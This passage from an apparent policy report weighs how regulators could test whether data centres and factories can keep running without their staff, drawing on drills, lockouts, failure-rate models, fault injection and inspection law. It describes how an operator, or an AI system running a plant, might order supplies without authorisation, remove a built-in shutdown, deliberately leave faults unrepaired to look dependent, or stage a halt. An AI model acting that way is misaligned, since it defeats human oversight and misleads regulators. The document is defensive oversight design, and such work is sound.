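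These runs are the closest precedent for a staff-withdrawal test, because the period was fixed in advance and the rules excluded every kind of help. But they tested engines, not ships, and the last one took place on land, at a Daimler Trucks site in Utah. Roa lists many other jobs a crewless ship would have to do for itself, such as cleaning clogged strainers, opening valves, shifting ballast and resetting machines after a fault. If a ship had ten such systems and each had an independent 90 percent chance of lasting 30 days, the chance of all ten lasting that long would be only 35 percent.

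The number of attempts also matters. The testing in Utah lasted 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September, so it presumably included preparation or an interrupted run. An engine with a 50 percent chance of completing a run would have an 88 percent chance of completing at least one of three attempts. The Navy needs engines that succeed nearly every time, but an autonomy regulator might worry about a plant that had succeeded even once.

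Complete ships have much less of a record. *Defiant*, a 55-metre vessel built with no provision for people on board, is meant to operate for up to a year without human intervention. It set sail in early September 2025, according to *NOMARS At-sea Demo* (2025) by DARPA, the American military's research agency. By the end of the month it was in Long Beach, California, and DARPA reported that it underwent engineering changes over the winter to improve its reliability. The plan for refuelling it at sea also relies on people, who would all be on the other ship.

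### Boilers and the 72-hour check

A steam boiler can explode, so boilers traditionally had an attendant. Modern ones can go for days without one. The European standard *Shell boilers requirements for equipment for the boiler*, published by the British standards body BSI, requires safety equipment to cut off the boiler's energy supply and lock it off automatically if the pressure or temperature goes outside the permitted limits. An annex to one edition recommends how to operate and test boilers that run for up to 24 or 72 hours without human intervention. Bosch gives 72 hours as the maximum for its boilers. British guidance in the trade journal PAPERmaking! (2019) requires a boiler operator to visit at least every day, or every 72 hours with additional monitoring.

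A boiler's lockout makes it depend on staff by design. Under guidelines from UNM (2022), a French engineering standards body, a boiler must not restart automatically after a fault has shut it down. The machinery may be able to relight the burner, but the control prevents it, much as driver monitoring stops a car that could have kept going.

The 72-hour limit sets when people must come, but it does not by itself stop the boiler. If nobody came, a boiler without faults would presumably keep making steam. If a timer cut off the burner after 72 hours unless somebody confirmed the check, the boiler would have a built-in dependence on staff here too.

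The limit is also a poor measure of how much work people do. On some Bosch boilers, somebody has to operate a valve several times a day to flush out salts and sludge that collect in the water. An automatic system can do this instead, but Bosch requires functional checks every 72 hours either way. A regulator that looked only at the interval between checks would not notice that a machine had replaced several human tasks a day.

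### Google's disaster drills

During its annual Disaster Recovery Testing, Google breaks live systems for several days and bars key staff, experts and managers from helping, according to the article *Weathering the Unexpected*. The scenario for an early drill, in 2007, was zombies taking over a data centre. Kripa Krishnan, a Google programme manager, said in Network Computing's *Google Vs. Zombies -- And Worse* that the drill was more about losing staff than machines, because zombies go after people.

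A later drill simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers shut down a nearby data centre and disconnected the headquarters, so offices elsewhere had to take over. Those offices had people with the right skills, but alerts could only be redirected to them through a system that the drill had disabled. The software for approving business decisions kept working, but the only people who could give critical approvals or appoint substitutes were all in Mountain View.

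During a simulated power cut, staff at one Google data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel for the generators without the usual approval from headquarters. Google had a procedure for emergency spending, but they did not know where to find it, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

The data centre needed permission from headquarters but not labour, and the people on site got around the need for permission. An AI system running a plant might do the same, for example by placing an order without authorisation. The need for a signature should therefore count as dependence only if a supplier would in practice refuse to deliver without it.

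Google also lets teams "prefail" a test, which means that the organisers exempt a service if its team already knows it would not survive. No team can avoid a test by declaring that its service would pass. An autonomy regulator could not offer the same exemption, because every operator would willingly declare that its plant would stop without its staff.

Repeating the drills makes Google less dependent on particular people, as intended. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 did, and discovered that the line could hold only 40. Repeated withdrawal tests might similarly reduce a chip plant's dependence on staff by showing the operator which human tasks it still had to automate. According to *Weathering the Unexpected*, the drills have also caused accidental outages and lost revenue, even with a command centre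 ready to reverse them.

### A pandemic on paper

In September and October 2007, American financial firms and regulators simulated a flu pandemic. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The FBIIC/FSSCC Pandemic Flu Exercise of 2007* (2008), more than 2,700 organisations registered. The exercise compressed 12 weeks of a pandemic into three. Organisers set the absence rate at 25 percent, then 49, then 35, and chose the absentees by the first letter of their surnames. Absentees could not work from home. Firms learned the letters a week in advance. Any firm that did not want to go through its staff records could assume the overall percentage instead.

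*Financial institutions consider consequences of pandemic flu* (CU Times, 2007) describes a table-top exercise in which firms worked out what would happen if staff were absent and answered questionnaires. With 25 percent of staff absent, they reported little effect on some operations for short periods, and generally reported the same at 35 percent. The Treasury concluded that the sector would cope. But the firms had volunteered, and more than a third of them had no pandemic plan when the exercise began. Large and medium-sized firms had generally tested home-working systems for less than half of their critical staff.

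Nearly 97 percent of participating firms found dependencies or gaps that needed more attention, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FBIIC/FSSCC Pandemic Flu Exercise* (2007), a media briefing. To meet their obligations at the pandemic's peak, 54.5 percent were setting up home working and 21.2 percent were making agreements with other organisations. As well as staff shortages, the scenario included power cuts, closed schools and slow internet connections.

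Choosing absentees by surname is a good way to include senior managers, whom a company might otherwise leave in place. But partial absence is a weak test when several people can do the same job. Suppose that a plant has ten essential tasks, that three different people can do each one, and that absences are independent:

| Share of staff absent | Chance that nobody is left for a particular task | Chance that at least one of the ten tasks has nobody |
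|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 2% | 15% |
| 35 percent | 4% | 35% |
| 49 percent | 12% | 71% |
| 100 percent | 100% | 100% |

A plant could get through a week at 25 percent absence without trouble and still stop within hours if everyone left.

### Leave that exposes fraud

Banks use staff absences to detect fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) says that employees in sensitive positions, such as those who handle trading or wire transfers, should be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The Federal Reserve explained in its covering letter that most frauds require the wrongdoer to be continually present.

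During the absence, the bank must block the employee's remote access, and colleagues should not carry out the employee's instructions. Someone else must do the employee's work every day, and the absence must last long enough for pending transactions to clear. The Federal Reserve considers the substitute especially important, because the substitute may notice something unusual.

An autonomy regulator could apply this idea by sending its own technicians to do some of a plant's jobs for two weeks. If a job was mostly for show, the substitute might find that the expected repairs weren't needed or that a machine had already done them. The plant would keep running, so staging a halt would not help the operator.

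But an embezzler usually hides the fraud from the bank, so the bank has every reason to cooperate with the check. Under an autonomy limit, the company itself would be doing the hiding. It could switch off the robots for two weeks and give the substitutes real repairs to do. Capacity that sat unused all year would also not need anyone continually present to conceal it, so a particular employee's absence would not expose it.

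### Strikes and lockouts

Labour disputes have removed staff from working plants for much longer than any drill. In a lockout, the employer keeps workers out until they accept its terms. ExxonMobil locked out about 650 workers at its refinery in Beaumont, Texas, in May 2021 and ran it for about ten months with managers and replacement workers. Most of the refineries involved in a 2015 national strike in the United States also kept running. Tesoro closed its refinery in Martinez, California, but about half of it was already shut for maintenance.

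Such disputes are still common. *Inside the nearly 5-month labor lockout at an Indiana refinery* (Ramirez-Franco, 2026) reports that BP locked out about 800 workers in mid-March 2026 at Whiting, the largest inland refinery in North America. The lockout was still going on in mid-October, according to In These Times' *They’re Trying to Starve Us*. CBS News' *New Jersey oil refinery, locked-out union workers reach tentative deal* reports that Phillips 66 reached a tentative deal with hundreds of workers it had locked out of the largest refinery on the East Coast.

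An employer in a lockout has good reason to keep output as high as possible, because it wants to show the union that it can manage without the locked-out workers. If output fell anyway, the regulator could be fairly confident that those workers had mattered. The regulator could ask for the daily production figures, the repair records and a list of jobs that nobody filled. A job that stayed empty for months with no effect on output was probably unnecessary for production, at least over that period.

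Continued output is harder to interpret, because the replacements may work very long hours. If a refinery's 800 staff normally worked 40 hours a week, about 445 replacements working 72 hours could supply the same labour, so the smaller headcount would not show that the refinery needed much less human work.

Output also does not show whether the plant is safe. Marathon locked out workers at its Martinez refinery, the one that Tesoro closed in 2015, which now makes biofuel. In November 2026, Gross (2026) reported in *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* that the state had fined the company for not properly training all of the replacements, which the state said had exposed them to potentially deadly hazards. A withdrawal test at a chip plant could carry a similar risk if the company brought in people who did not know how to handle its toxic gases.

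### Living at work during COVID-19

During the pandemic in 2020, some facilities had a small group of workers live on site and kept everyone else out. At Braskem's plant in Marcus Hook, Pennsylvania, 43 workers moved in for 28 days and worked 12-hour shifts making polypropylene, a plastic used in masks and medical gowns. The operator of New York's electricity grid had some of its control room staff live on site for weeks.

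Data centres mostly kept their technicians too. American federal guidance listed data centre operators as essential workers, and many companies restricted visitors and postponed non-urgent maintenance. Office staff worked from home, so anyone judging by an empty car park would have greatly overestimated how far these facilities could run without people.

A plant can postpone inspections and filter changes for a while, and its output may not fall until long after the work was due. At Marcus Hook, 43 people were enough for four weeks, but the plant might have needed more people, or different ones, over a year.

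### Lights-out factories

A lights-out factory can run with nobody on the production floor, so it doesn't need the lights on. The best-known example belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company that uses robots to build other robots. In the early 2000s, a FANUC executive said the robots could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days at a time. That figure is the company's stated maximum, and the factory may still have had maintenance staff.

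Unattended shifts are much more common in metalworking. During the day, workers load blocks of metal onto pallets, fit sharp tools and check the programs. At night the machine processes the pallets in turn. With 24 pallets at 40 minutes each, it can run unattended for 16 hours. In the morning the workers remove the finished parts, clear away the metal shavings and replace worn tools.

The share of hours a plant runs without staff is a bad measure of how much it depends on them. A workshop could be unattended for two thirds of every day yet stop on the first morning that nobody came, while a plant with a technician on every shift might be able to run for months without any of them. The longest period a plant has run without any human help is better evidence, provided the regulator also knows what the workers prepared beforehand and had to repair afterwards.

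### Who took over the work

The Navy's engine runs were the only case in which nobody took over the missing people's work. In the other cases, people elsewhere, longer hours or earlier preparation covered at least part of that work.

The long lockouts are only limited evidence that facilities usually last longer without their staff than people expect. Few of the people involved recorded a prediction beforehand, and a company that expected its refinery to stop would be less likely to lock out the workers. Google's drills, by contrast, often found dependencies that nobody had expected.

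Substitutes for the usual staff can change a test's verdict. The data centre in the earlier example lost half a percent of its working servers a day. After 180 days its output was down to 41 percent of normal, so it counted as dependent. If managers and visiting contractors did three fifths of the repairs, it would lose only 0.2 percent a day. Its output would still be at 70 percent after 180 days, and it would count as not dependent, although its machines could do no more than before. Observers who measured only output could not tell whether people or robots had done those repairs.

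## Designing a staff-withdrawal test

In lockouts and disaster drills, other people usually took over at least some of the absent workers' jobs. A regulator running its own test could keep them out, but it would first have to decide who must leave, what may still enter the building and when the test ends. A data centre under an autonomy limit would comply only if it stopped during the test, unlike the Navy's engines, which passed if they kept running for 30 days.

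### A protocol for a data centre

These rules are for a data centre with 10,000 servers. Its licence requires computing capacity to fall below half of normal within a set period after the staff leave.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who leaves? | Everyone who works at the site or sends it commands, including contractors, suppliers' support staff and operators in other cities |
| Who stays? | Observers, guards and a safety crew, all working for the regulator, who may not operate or repair anything except to prevent harm |
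| What still arrives? | Grid power, water, customers' computing jobs, and spare parts ordered before the test, which observers leave in the loading bay |
| What does the regulator cut? | Remote logins by people, telephone support, visits, and deliveries of new robots or software |
| What do observers record? | Computing capacity, faults, repairs, movements of machines, and commands from outside |
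| How long does the test last? | The whole period in the licence, even if the site stops early, because its machines might restart it |
| Who may abort it? | An independent safety officer |
| What counts as a halt? | Capacity falls below half of normal and stays there until the period ends, and observers trace the cause to work that people normally do |

Remote operators matter even if there are very few. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform for training AI on about 2,000 chips that recovered from hardware failures largely automatically and passed few problems to people. If a test let such operators keep working, a site might keep running with their help and wrongly appear autonomous.

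If a site's control software runs elsewhere, the regulator should leave the software's connection open, block the accounts that people use, and put observers in the remote control rooms. Cutting every connection could stop the site.

Inspectors should arrive without warning and record a digital fingerprint of the control software before they explain why they have come. Otherwise the operator could load a simpler version for the test.

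Observers should measure capacity themselves by sending jobs with known answers to randomly chosen servers. The answers must be known because some damaged chips make errors that ordinary checks miss, according to *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026). If the site trains AI models, observers should also measure how much training it completes. In *HardwareDx*, an account of Google's system for diagnosing broken machines, Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) report that one failure in a training cluster often halts the whole job and leaves thousands of other chips idle.

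An aborted test should count as no result, and the regulator should repeat it. If an abort counted as a halt, an operator could comply by creating an emergency on the second day.

### How long the test must last

Most of a data centre's hardware keeps working for a while when nobody maintains it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers, which need hands-on repairs at a rate of 5 percent a year and get none. After t years, 10,000 × e^(−0.05t) servers still work. About 4 fail in three days and 41 in thirty. Capacity takes 2.1 years to fall to 90 percent and nearly 14 years to fall to half, by which time the servers would be obsolete.

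A three-day test would therefore measure capacity at 99.96 percent, even at a site with no robots. The regulator might conclude that the site could run itself when it was slowly losing capacity.

Rare jobs can matter more than common ones, and a short test can miss them. Suppose the cooling plant needs a person once every 60 days on average, at random times. The chance that this happens at least once in t days is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is 5 percent for a three-day test and 39 percent for a thirty-day test. Reaching 95 percent takes about 180 days. Even if the need arises during the test, a backup pump might keep the servers cool until after the test, so the dependence on staff would go unnoticed.

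Observers can learn more from a short test if they count unrepaired faults as well as measure capacity. In thirty days, a site without robots should accumulate about 41 broken servers, though the number would usually vary between 29 and 54 by chance. If the logs recorded 41 failures but only 10 servers were still broken, something must have repaired the others. A three-day test is too short for this, because the expected number is only 4 and any number from 1 to 8 would be normal.

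### Published repair rates

The assumed 5 percent a year is plausible for ordinary cloud servers. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023), a study of servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, calculates that 22 percent of servers would have a memory or storage failure within six years, even with optimistic assumptions about the parts. That is nearly 4 percent a year, and the paper reports that real repair rates are typically higher.

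Sealed data centres show how long servers can last without hands-on repairs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes Microsoft's Project Natick, which left 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. One explanation is that the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen, which prevents corrosion, and another is that nobody was there to bump into equipment or pull out the wrong cable. If the second explanation is right, servers in an ordinary data centre might also fail less often once the staff had left, and the site would take longer to stop.

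AI servers fail much more often, but many of their failures do not need a person. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 machines with eight AI chips each. That is half a percent of the machines a day, the same rate as in the earlier example of a data centre that halved its output in 139 days. But ten of the 17 failures were of types that normally need only a restart or a reset, which software can do. If the other seven had all needed a person, the rate of failures needing a person would be 0.2 percent of the machines a day.

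*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many of the failures required repair by the vendor. The table applies these rates to 10,000 servers and assumes that every failure needs hands-on repair, so it probably overstates the speed of decay.

| Hands-on repairs needed | Servers lost in 3 days | Servers lost in 30 days | Time to fall to 90 percent | Time to fall to 50 percent |
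|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a year (assumed) | 4 | 41 | 2.1 years | 14 years |
| 2 percent a month (IBM, low) | 20 | 200 | 5 months | 2.9 years |
| 5 percent a month (IBM, high) | 50 | 490 | 2 months | 14 months |
| 0.2 percent a day (Lablup, at most) | 60 | 590 | 52 days | 11 months |

At all of these rates, a site with no robots would still have more than 90 percent of its servers after thirty days. A law that required capacity to halve within a month would therefore make nearly every data centre illegal, including those that depended completely on technicians in the long run. Legislators would have to require a smaller drop or allow a longer period. They could also require a control that shut the site down when nobody confirmed an inspection, but the site's machines might be able to remove that control.

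The age of the hardware matters too. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes an AI model and the cluster that trained it, says that engineers reduced the cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. If every failure needed a person to fix it, the cluster would lose half its capacity 34 days after staff left at the higher rate, and after almost two years at the lower rate. A test soon after opening could therefore make a site look much more dependent on staff than it would be a year later.

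Software can also keep a site running longer without staff, with no added robots. Lyu and colleagues describe a system that switches off a broken memory module or drive and keeps the rest of the server running. In their simulations, it cut repairs by 50 to 60 percent without reducing the capacity available to customers. When they simulated repair visits up to a year apart, capacity stayed within roughly 5 percent of what immediate repairs would provide.

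Those simulations leave out power, cooling and network maintenance. At Azure, server repairs take up about half of technicians' working hours, and these other duties presumably account for much of the rest. Lyu and colleagues do not report how often they arise, so the figure of one cooling problem every 60 days is an assumption. A regulator that trusted the site's maintenance records could use the rate from those instead.

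Network failures may be the first thing to stop an AI data centre after staff withdraw. Converge Digest quotes a Google engineer as saying that a typical cluster of Google's TPUv4 chips has about a million optical links, and that 0.004 percent of them fail each day. That is about 40 failed links a day, or 1,200 in a thirty-day test. Some would recover without help, but technicians often have to unplug a transceiver, the small module that connects an optical fibre to a machine, and plug it back in. Teague and colleagues consider this hands-on work a severe obstacle to large training runs underwater. They think a government could overcome it by installing many spare links, at considerable cost.

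Training can also stop suddenly when the spare machines run out. Lablup's cluster used 60 machines for training and kept three in reserve. If failures that needed a technician occurred at a rate of seven every 55 days and no technician came, the fourth would occur after about 31 days on average. Training would then stop with more than 90 percent of the machines still working, unless software could rearrange the job to run on 59.

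### Breaking things on purpose

A regulator that could not wait months for faults to occur could introduce them. If 5 percent of servers need a hands-on repair each year, a site with 10,000 servers needs about 500 repairs. Inspectors could create 500 faults on the first day, or a sample of 50 with the same mix as the site's repair records. They could loosen transceivers, smear the ends of optical fibres, install dead fans, and close the valve on one of two cooling pumps.

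A staff-withdrawal test would have to use faults that need physical repair, such as a loose transceiver that a person or robot must reseat. Engineers already inject faults to test whether AI infrastructure recovers automatically, but crashing a program tests only whether software can restart it.

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians at Microsoft's data centres usually repair a bad optical link. They first reseat the transceiver by taking it out, waiting a few seconds and putting it back. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre. Next they replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch. Inspectors could introduce faults that need each of these repairs and see which ones the site's machines fix. For example, the machines might reseat loose transceivers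 but fail to replace damaged cables.

A repair made while nobody was in the building would be strong evidence of autonomous capacity. Unlike steady output, it would also show which task the machines could do.

Inspectors can also measure slow decay directly by introducing faults. If they created a year's worth of server faults and capacity fell by only 5 percent, they would know that a year without server repairs would not necessarily stop the site. This test would not show how a year without maintenance would affect the pumps and filters.

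An operator that wanted to hide its robots' abilities could tell them to leave every fault alone. If inspectors broke fifty servers, all fifty would still be broken after a month, as they would be at a site without robots. Mixing introduced faults with natural ones would not help, because the robots could ignore both. Failing a test is weak evidence of inability in general, because the failure may be deliberate. Introduced faults would mostly catch operators who had not realised they should hide what their robots can do, or whose repair software acted before anybody switched it off.

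### Investigating a halt

A staged halt must have a cause, and investigators can assess whether that cause is believable by working backwards from the stop. If training stopped because too many links were down, and the links were down because nobody reseated the transceivers, they would check how the site had handled the same fault before the test.

The site's own repair system may keep a useful record. Facebook (2020) described software that finds a broken server and tries to fix it, if necessary by reinstalling the server's software. The system creates a ticket for a technician only if the server needs manual repair, so a year of tickets would show which faults normally needed people. If software had cleared a fault 200 times before the test, the operator would need to explain why the same fault required a technician during it.

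A halt soon after staff leave can also suggest that the operator staged it. Suppose a fault that would stop the site if left unrepaired occurs on average once every 60 days. The chance of one in the first two days of a test is 3.3 percent. One early halt could be bad luck, but the chance of one in each of two separate tests is only about 0.1 percent. An operator could avoid this suspicion by waiting a few weeks before staging the halt.

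Investigators should then look for tools that could have done the missing task. If a site stopped because nobody was there to plug in transceivers, they would search for robot arms, suitable grippers, cameras pointed at cables, and software that could direct them. They would also need to know what current robots can do. In 2024, Hong and colleagues had prototypes that could reseat and clean transceivers, but they thought a fully self-maintaining data centre was many years away. Microsoft has since demonstrated a two-armed robot that moves cables aside with one arm and inserts a transceiver with the other.

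Companies are also trying such machines in working data centres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* reports that Meta has been testing two-armed robots on cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, and that they work under supervision and are slower than technicians. tbreak, relaying a report by WIRED, adds that the robots struggle with cables on the floor and need people to open doors for them or guide them between buildings.

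A data centre could stop during the test because its robots could not open a door. That would be real dependence on people, but the operator could end it by installing an automatic door. Investigators should estimate how long the operator would need to replace the human task that caused the halt, and should give little weight to a dependence that the operator could end in a day.

The most demanding countermeasure would be for the regulator to hire outside engineers to try to run the site, and pay them a large bonus if they kept it going with only the machines already there. The engineers could change the software and send the robots commands, but could not touch anything themselves. They should have the best available AI models, because an AI system trying to run the site would have the knowledge those models provide.

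If outside engineers failed to keep a plant running, that would be better evidence than the operator's failure, because the engineers would want to succeed. In the earlier example of 1,000 plants, 200 had hidden capacity, and a plant that halted still had a 19 percent chance of having it. Suppose that outside engineers could keep 70 percent of those 200 running, along with the same 5 percent of dependent plants as before. A plant that halted would then have a 7 percent chance of having hidden capacity.

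The 70 percent is a guess and may be optimistic, because the outside engineers would know the site less well than its staff. The operator could also have erased the program that coordinated the robots and kept a copy elsewhere, so that the engineers had to write a new one. They might need months to prepare, and would rely on the operator to answer their questions, which an operator with something to hide would do badly.

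### Danger, cost and unwanted lessons

The test would be too dangerous at some plants. A chip plant uses toxic gases, a refinery can explode, and even a data centre has batteries that can catch fire. A safety crew could remain on site, and observers should record everything it has to do, because each intervention is work that the machines did not do. If a plant cannot be left in a safe state, the regulator should not withdraw its staff and would have to rely on searches and documents instead.

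*Weathering the Unexpected*, which describes Google's drills, recommends starting with small exercises, having a technical team review each one, and preparing a way to reverse it. Engineers can first try a new test on a separate copy of the system, although the results may be less realistic if the copy differs from the real one. A regulator could withdraw staff from one room on a quiet weekend before withdrawing them from the whole site.

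A more general problem is that the test would cost the most at sites that complied with the law. If each of the 10,000 servers had eight AI chips and each chip earned $2 an hour, the site would earn $3.84 million a day. Over a thirty-day test, a site that lost only 41 servers would forgo about $240,000, while one that stopped after three days would forgo about $104 million.

The government could compensate operators for lost production, but then they could stage a halt at no cost to themselves. It could reduce the total cost by testing a few randomly chosen sites each year. It could also give customers time to move urgent work elsewhere, but this would require some notice, which the operator could use to prepare.

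Testing one hall would also be cheaper, but it would provide less information. If 5 percent of servers need hands-on repair each year, a hall with 500 servers would need only about two repairs in thirty days. The hall would take 600 days to reach the 41 repairs that the whole site would need in a month. Deliberately introducing faults could make up some of the difference.

The third objection is that tests would teach operators to do without people, much as Google's drills made it less dependent on particular employees. An autonomy regulator would give a company, or an AI system that ran its plant, a list of the remaining human tasks in order of urgency. Outside engineers who managed to run a site would also write the software that made it autonomous.

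The regulator could forbid the operator to automate any task that the test had shown to be necessary, and check those tasks on later visits. It could also take away the outside engineers' software and test each site rarely. The operator would still know which tasks had needed staff. But a company that wanted to remove its staff could run the same test privately, and its repair tickets already record most of what people do. The test would most help companies that had never thought about running without staff. That seems a good reason to test a sample of sites occasionally instead of every site every year.

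### Withdrawing one task at a time

The regulator can reduce many of these problems by withdrawing people from one task while all other work continues. For example, technicians could stop reseating transceivers but continue all other repairs. Observers would then see whether failed links accumulated or whether something fixed them.

This lets the regulator choose a suitable test length for each task. For a 95 percent chance that a task will be needed at least once, the test must last about three times the average interval between needs. If 40 links fail a day, that is less than two hours. If a cooling problem occurs every 60 days, it is still 180 days, but only the cooling engineers would have to stay away for that time. Production would continue, and the engineers could return as soon as the safety officer saw a problem.

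Testing one task would also help the regulator judge new machines as they arrived. Sheera (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* that a Meta data centre worker estimated a robot that swaps network cables could take over up to 80 percent of some employees' work. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company needed more workers. If cabling continued at normal speed after the staff who did it left, the regulator would have better evidence than either statement.

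The regulator could also test a site's dependence on expert knowledge separately from its dependence on manual work. Google's system diagnoses a fault and prescribes a repair, which a technician carries out. If several attempts fail, the case goes to expert technicians. Wen and colleagues report that the system has run for six months in more than 50 clusters. Withdrawing only the experts would show how many machines stayed broken without them. If very few did, the site would mainly need people who could follow instructions. One Meta worker told reporters that the company already wanted "smart hands", people just capable enough to follow an AI's instructions.

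Partial withdrawal would miss problems that arise only when several groups are absent. For example, a cooling fault might be harmless while electricians are there to restart a pump, but shut down the site when they are not. The remaining staff might also secretly do the forbidden task, so the regulator would need an observer wherever the task could come up. An operator hiding what its robots can do could still switch off the relevant ones and let the broken links pile up. But it would have to do so for every task the regulator chose, and for six months for the cooling plant, while its remaining staff could see that machines they had seen working were now idle.

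## What access a regulator would need

A regulator can compare technicians' hours with the number of repairs using only paperwork. For a full staff-withdrawal test, observers have to enter the building, read the control software and sit in remote control rooms, and the regulator must have the power to stop production. The table starts with the access that intrudes least on the operator.

| Access | What it could show | Checks that need it |
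|---|---|---|
| Payroll and contractor records | Who worked at the site, and when | Comparing hours with repairs; surprise visits |
| Maintenance tickets | Which repairs people did and which machines did | Comparing hours with repairs; auditing a dependence case; investigating a halt |
| Purchases of robots and spare parts | Machines that could replace staff, and how long the stocks would last | Searches; choosing the length of a withdrawal test |
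| Power and network data | Output, and logins from outside | Withdrawal tests |
| Free movement on site | Undeclared robots, charging points and locked rooms | Surprise visits; searches; withdrawal tests |
| Remote control rooms | Whether people or software send the commands | Surprise visits; withdrawal tests |
| Control software and update rights | Tasks the machines could do, and who could remove a built-in stop | Type approval; searches; trials by outside engineers |
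| Confidential interviews and whistleblowers' reports | Work that people do only for show, and plans to stage a halt | Searches; investigating a halt |
| Authority to order a withdrawal test | How output falls without staff | Withdrawal tests |

### From timesheets to test orders

Payroll records are most useful for days when few people come to work. If a data centre has 40 technicians on a normal weekday and four on Christmas Day but completes the same number of repairs on both days, machines or undeclared workers are probably doing most of them. Many sites hire technicians through contractors, so the regulator would need the contractors' timesheets too.

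The operator writes its own maintenance tickets and could enter a technician's name for a repair that a robot did. Inspectors could compare the tickets with records the operator does not control, such as the manufacturer's count of broken parts returned under warranty. Sellers' records could confirm which robots the operator bought, and the proposed monitoring of robot production would supply some of those records. They would not show robots the operator built itself.

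According to Ansari, cloud companies already record power use, network traffic and the hours customers use each chip, partly for billing. A regulator could use the chip-hours to measure a data centre's output without entering it. Software has identified AI training from data like these with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. The data would reveal less about staff. Network records could show that somebody outside the site logs in every day, but encryption would hide what that person does.

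Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready yet. They are writing about AI chips, but inspectors could count robots in the same way. A right to move freely around the site would not cover remote control rooms, which may belong to a supplier. The licence could list every room and company that can send commands to the plant, and forbid the operator to connect any that had not agreed to inspection.

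To judge a built-in stop, inspectors would have to know what the control software does now and who can change it. They would need a list of the accounts that can install updates, a history of past updates and a copy of the software to run in a test system. They should be able to read the software but not alter it. If the regulator's accounts could send commands, anybody who stole an inspector's password could shut down the plant or keep it running.

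Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. American workplace safety inspectors may already question employees in private. If an autonomy inspector interviewed only one technician, the company would know who had talked. It would be safer to interview 20 people chosen at random, along with any who had secretly asked to take part. The law would also have to override confidentiality agreements. In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over agreements that could discourage employees from reporting wrongdoing, although the SEC knew of no one the agreements had stopped.

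A withdrawal order is the most intrusive power because the operator can lose weeks of production. A law could limit how often the regulator may use it and require testing single tasks before the whole site, unless inspectors had found something suspicious.

### Warrants, secrets and borders

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution required a federal safety inspector to have a warrant to inspect a business whose owner had refused him entry. The inspector had visited Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, in September 1975. He told the owner that nobody had complained and that the business had come up in the agency's selection process.

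Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. The agency can show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, without showing that the business has probably broken the law. A random draw from a list of licensed plants should therefore qualify. The Court also accepted that an agency could obtain a warrant without telling the business first. An autonomy inspector should get a warrant this way before every surprise visit, because an operator that turned the inspector away could move its robots overnight before the inspector returned with a warrant.

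American law allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, if the inspections are necessary and the statute limits their time, place and scope. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Chip plants and data centres would probably not qualify today. A new law could require facilities to consent to inspection as a condition of their licence, as nuclear regulators do, but a court might still ask whether the condition was reasonable.

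In *Patel*, the Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing. An operator might challenge a sudden demand for maintenance tickets on the same grounds, and edit the tickets while it waited for a ruling. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring every operator to file its tickets weekly.

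European law protects business premises too. In 1985 French competition inspectors searched 56 companies without a court's permission. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002) that the searches violated the right to respect for the home, which can cover a company's offices, because the inspectors had wide powers and few safeguards applied. The European Commission's competition inspectors can still enter offices without a prior court order, partly because companies can challenge the inspection in court afterwards. The Commission can also fine companies that obstruct an inspection, and in 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal on a room where inspectors had left documents overnight.

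Trade secret law restricts what a regulator may publish more than what it may see. US federal officials commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes data it had promised to keep secret.

Some data centres do classified military work. Inspectors there would need security clearances and might be unable to publish any of their findings. A regulator could keep a small team with clearances for these sites. If the law exempted these sites instead, an operator with both classified and ordinary sites could put its most autonomous machines in the exempt ones.

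A regulator also needs another country's permission to enter a facility there. The US Food and Drug Administration can block imports from a foreign drug factory that refuses inspection, but a foreign data centre sells its computing over a network, so there may be no shipment to stop at the border. The regulator's government could instead forbid domestic companies to use the site, or refuse to export advanced chips to it until inspectors had visited.

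### How far AI companies admit outsiders

No AI company is known to have invited inspectors to check whether its data centres could run without staff. But several have given outsiders access to their models and internal records, and the terms of that access show what companies will accept when no law requires it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI company can give. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, audits include physical inspections at short notice, and auditors should be able to rule out any significant deception by the company.

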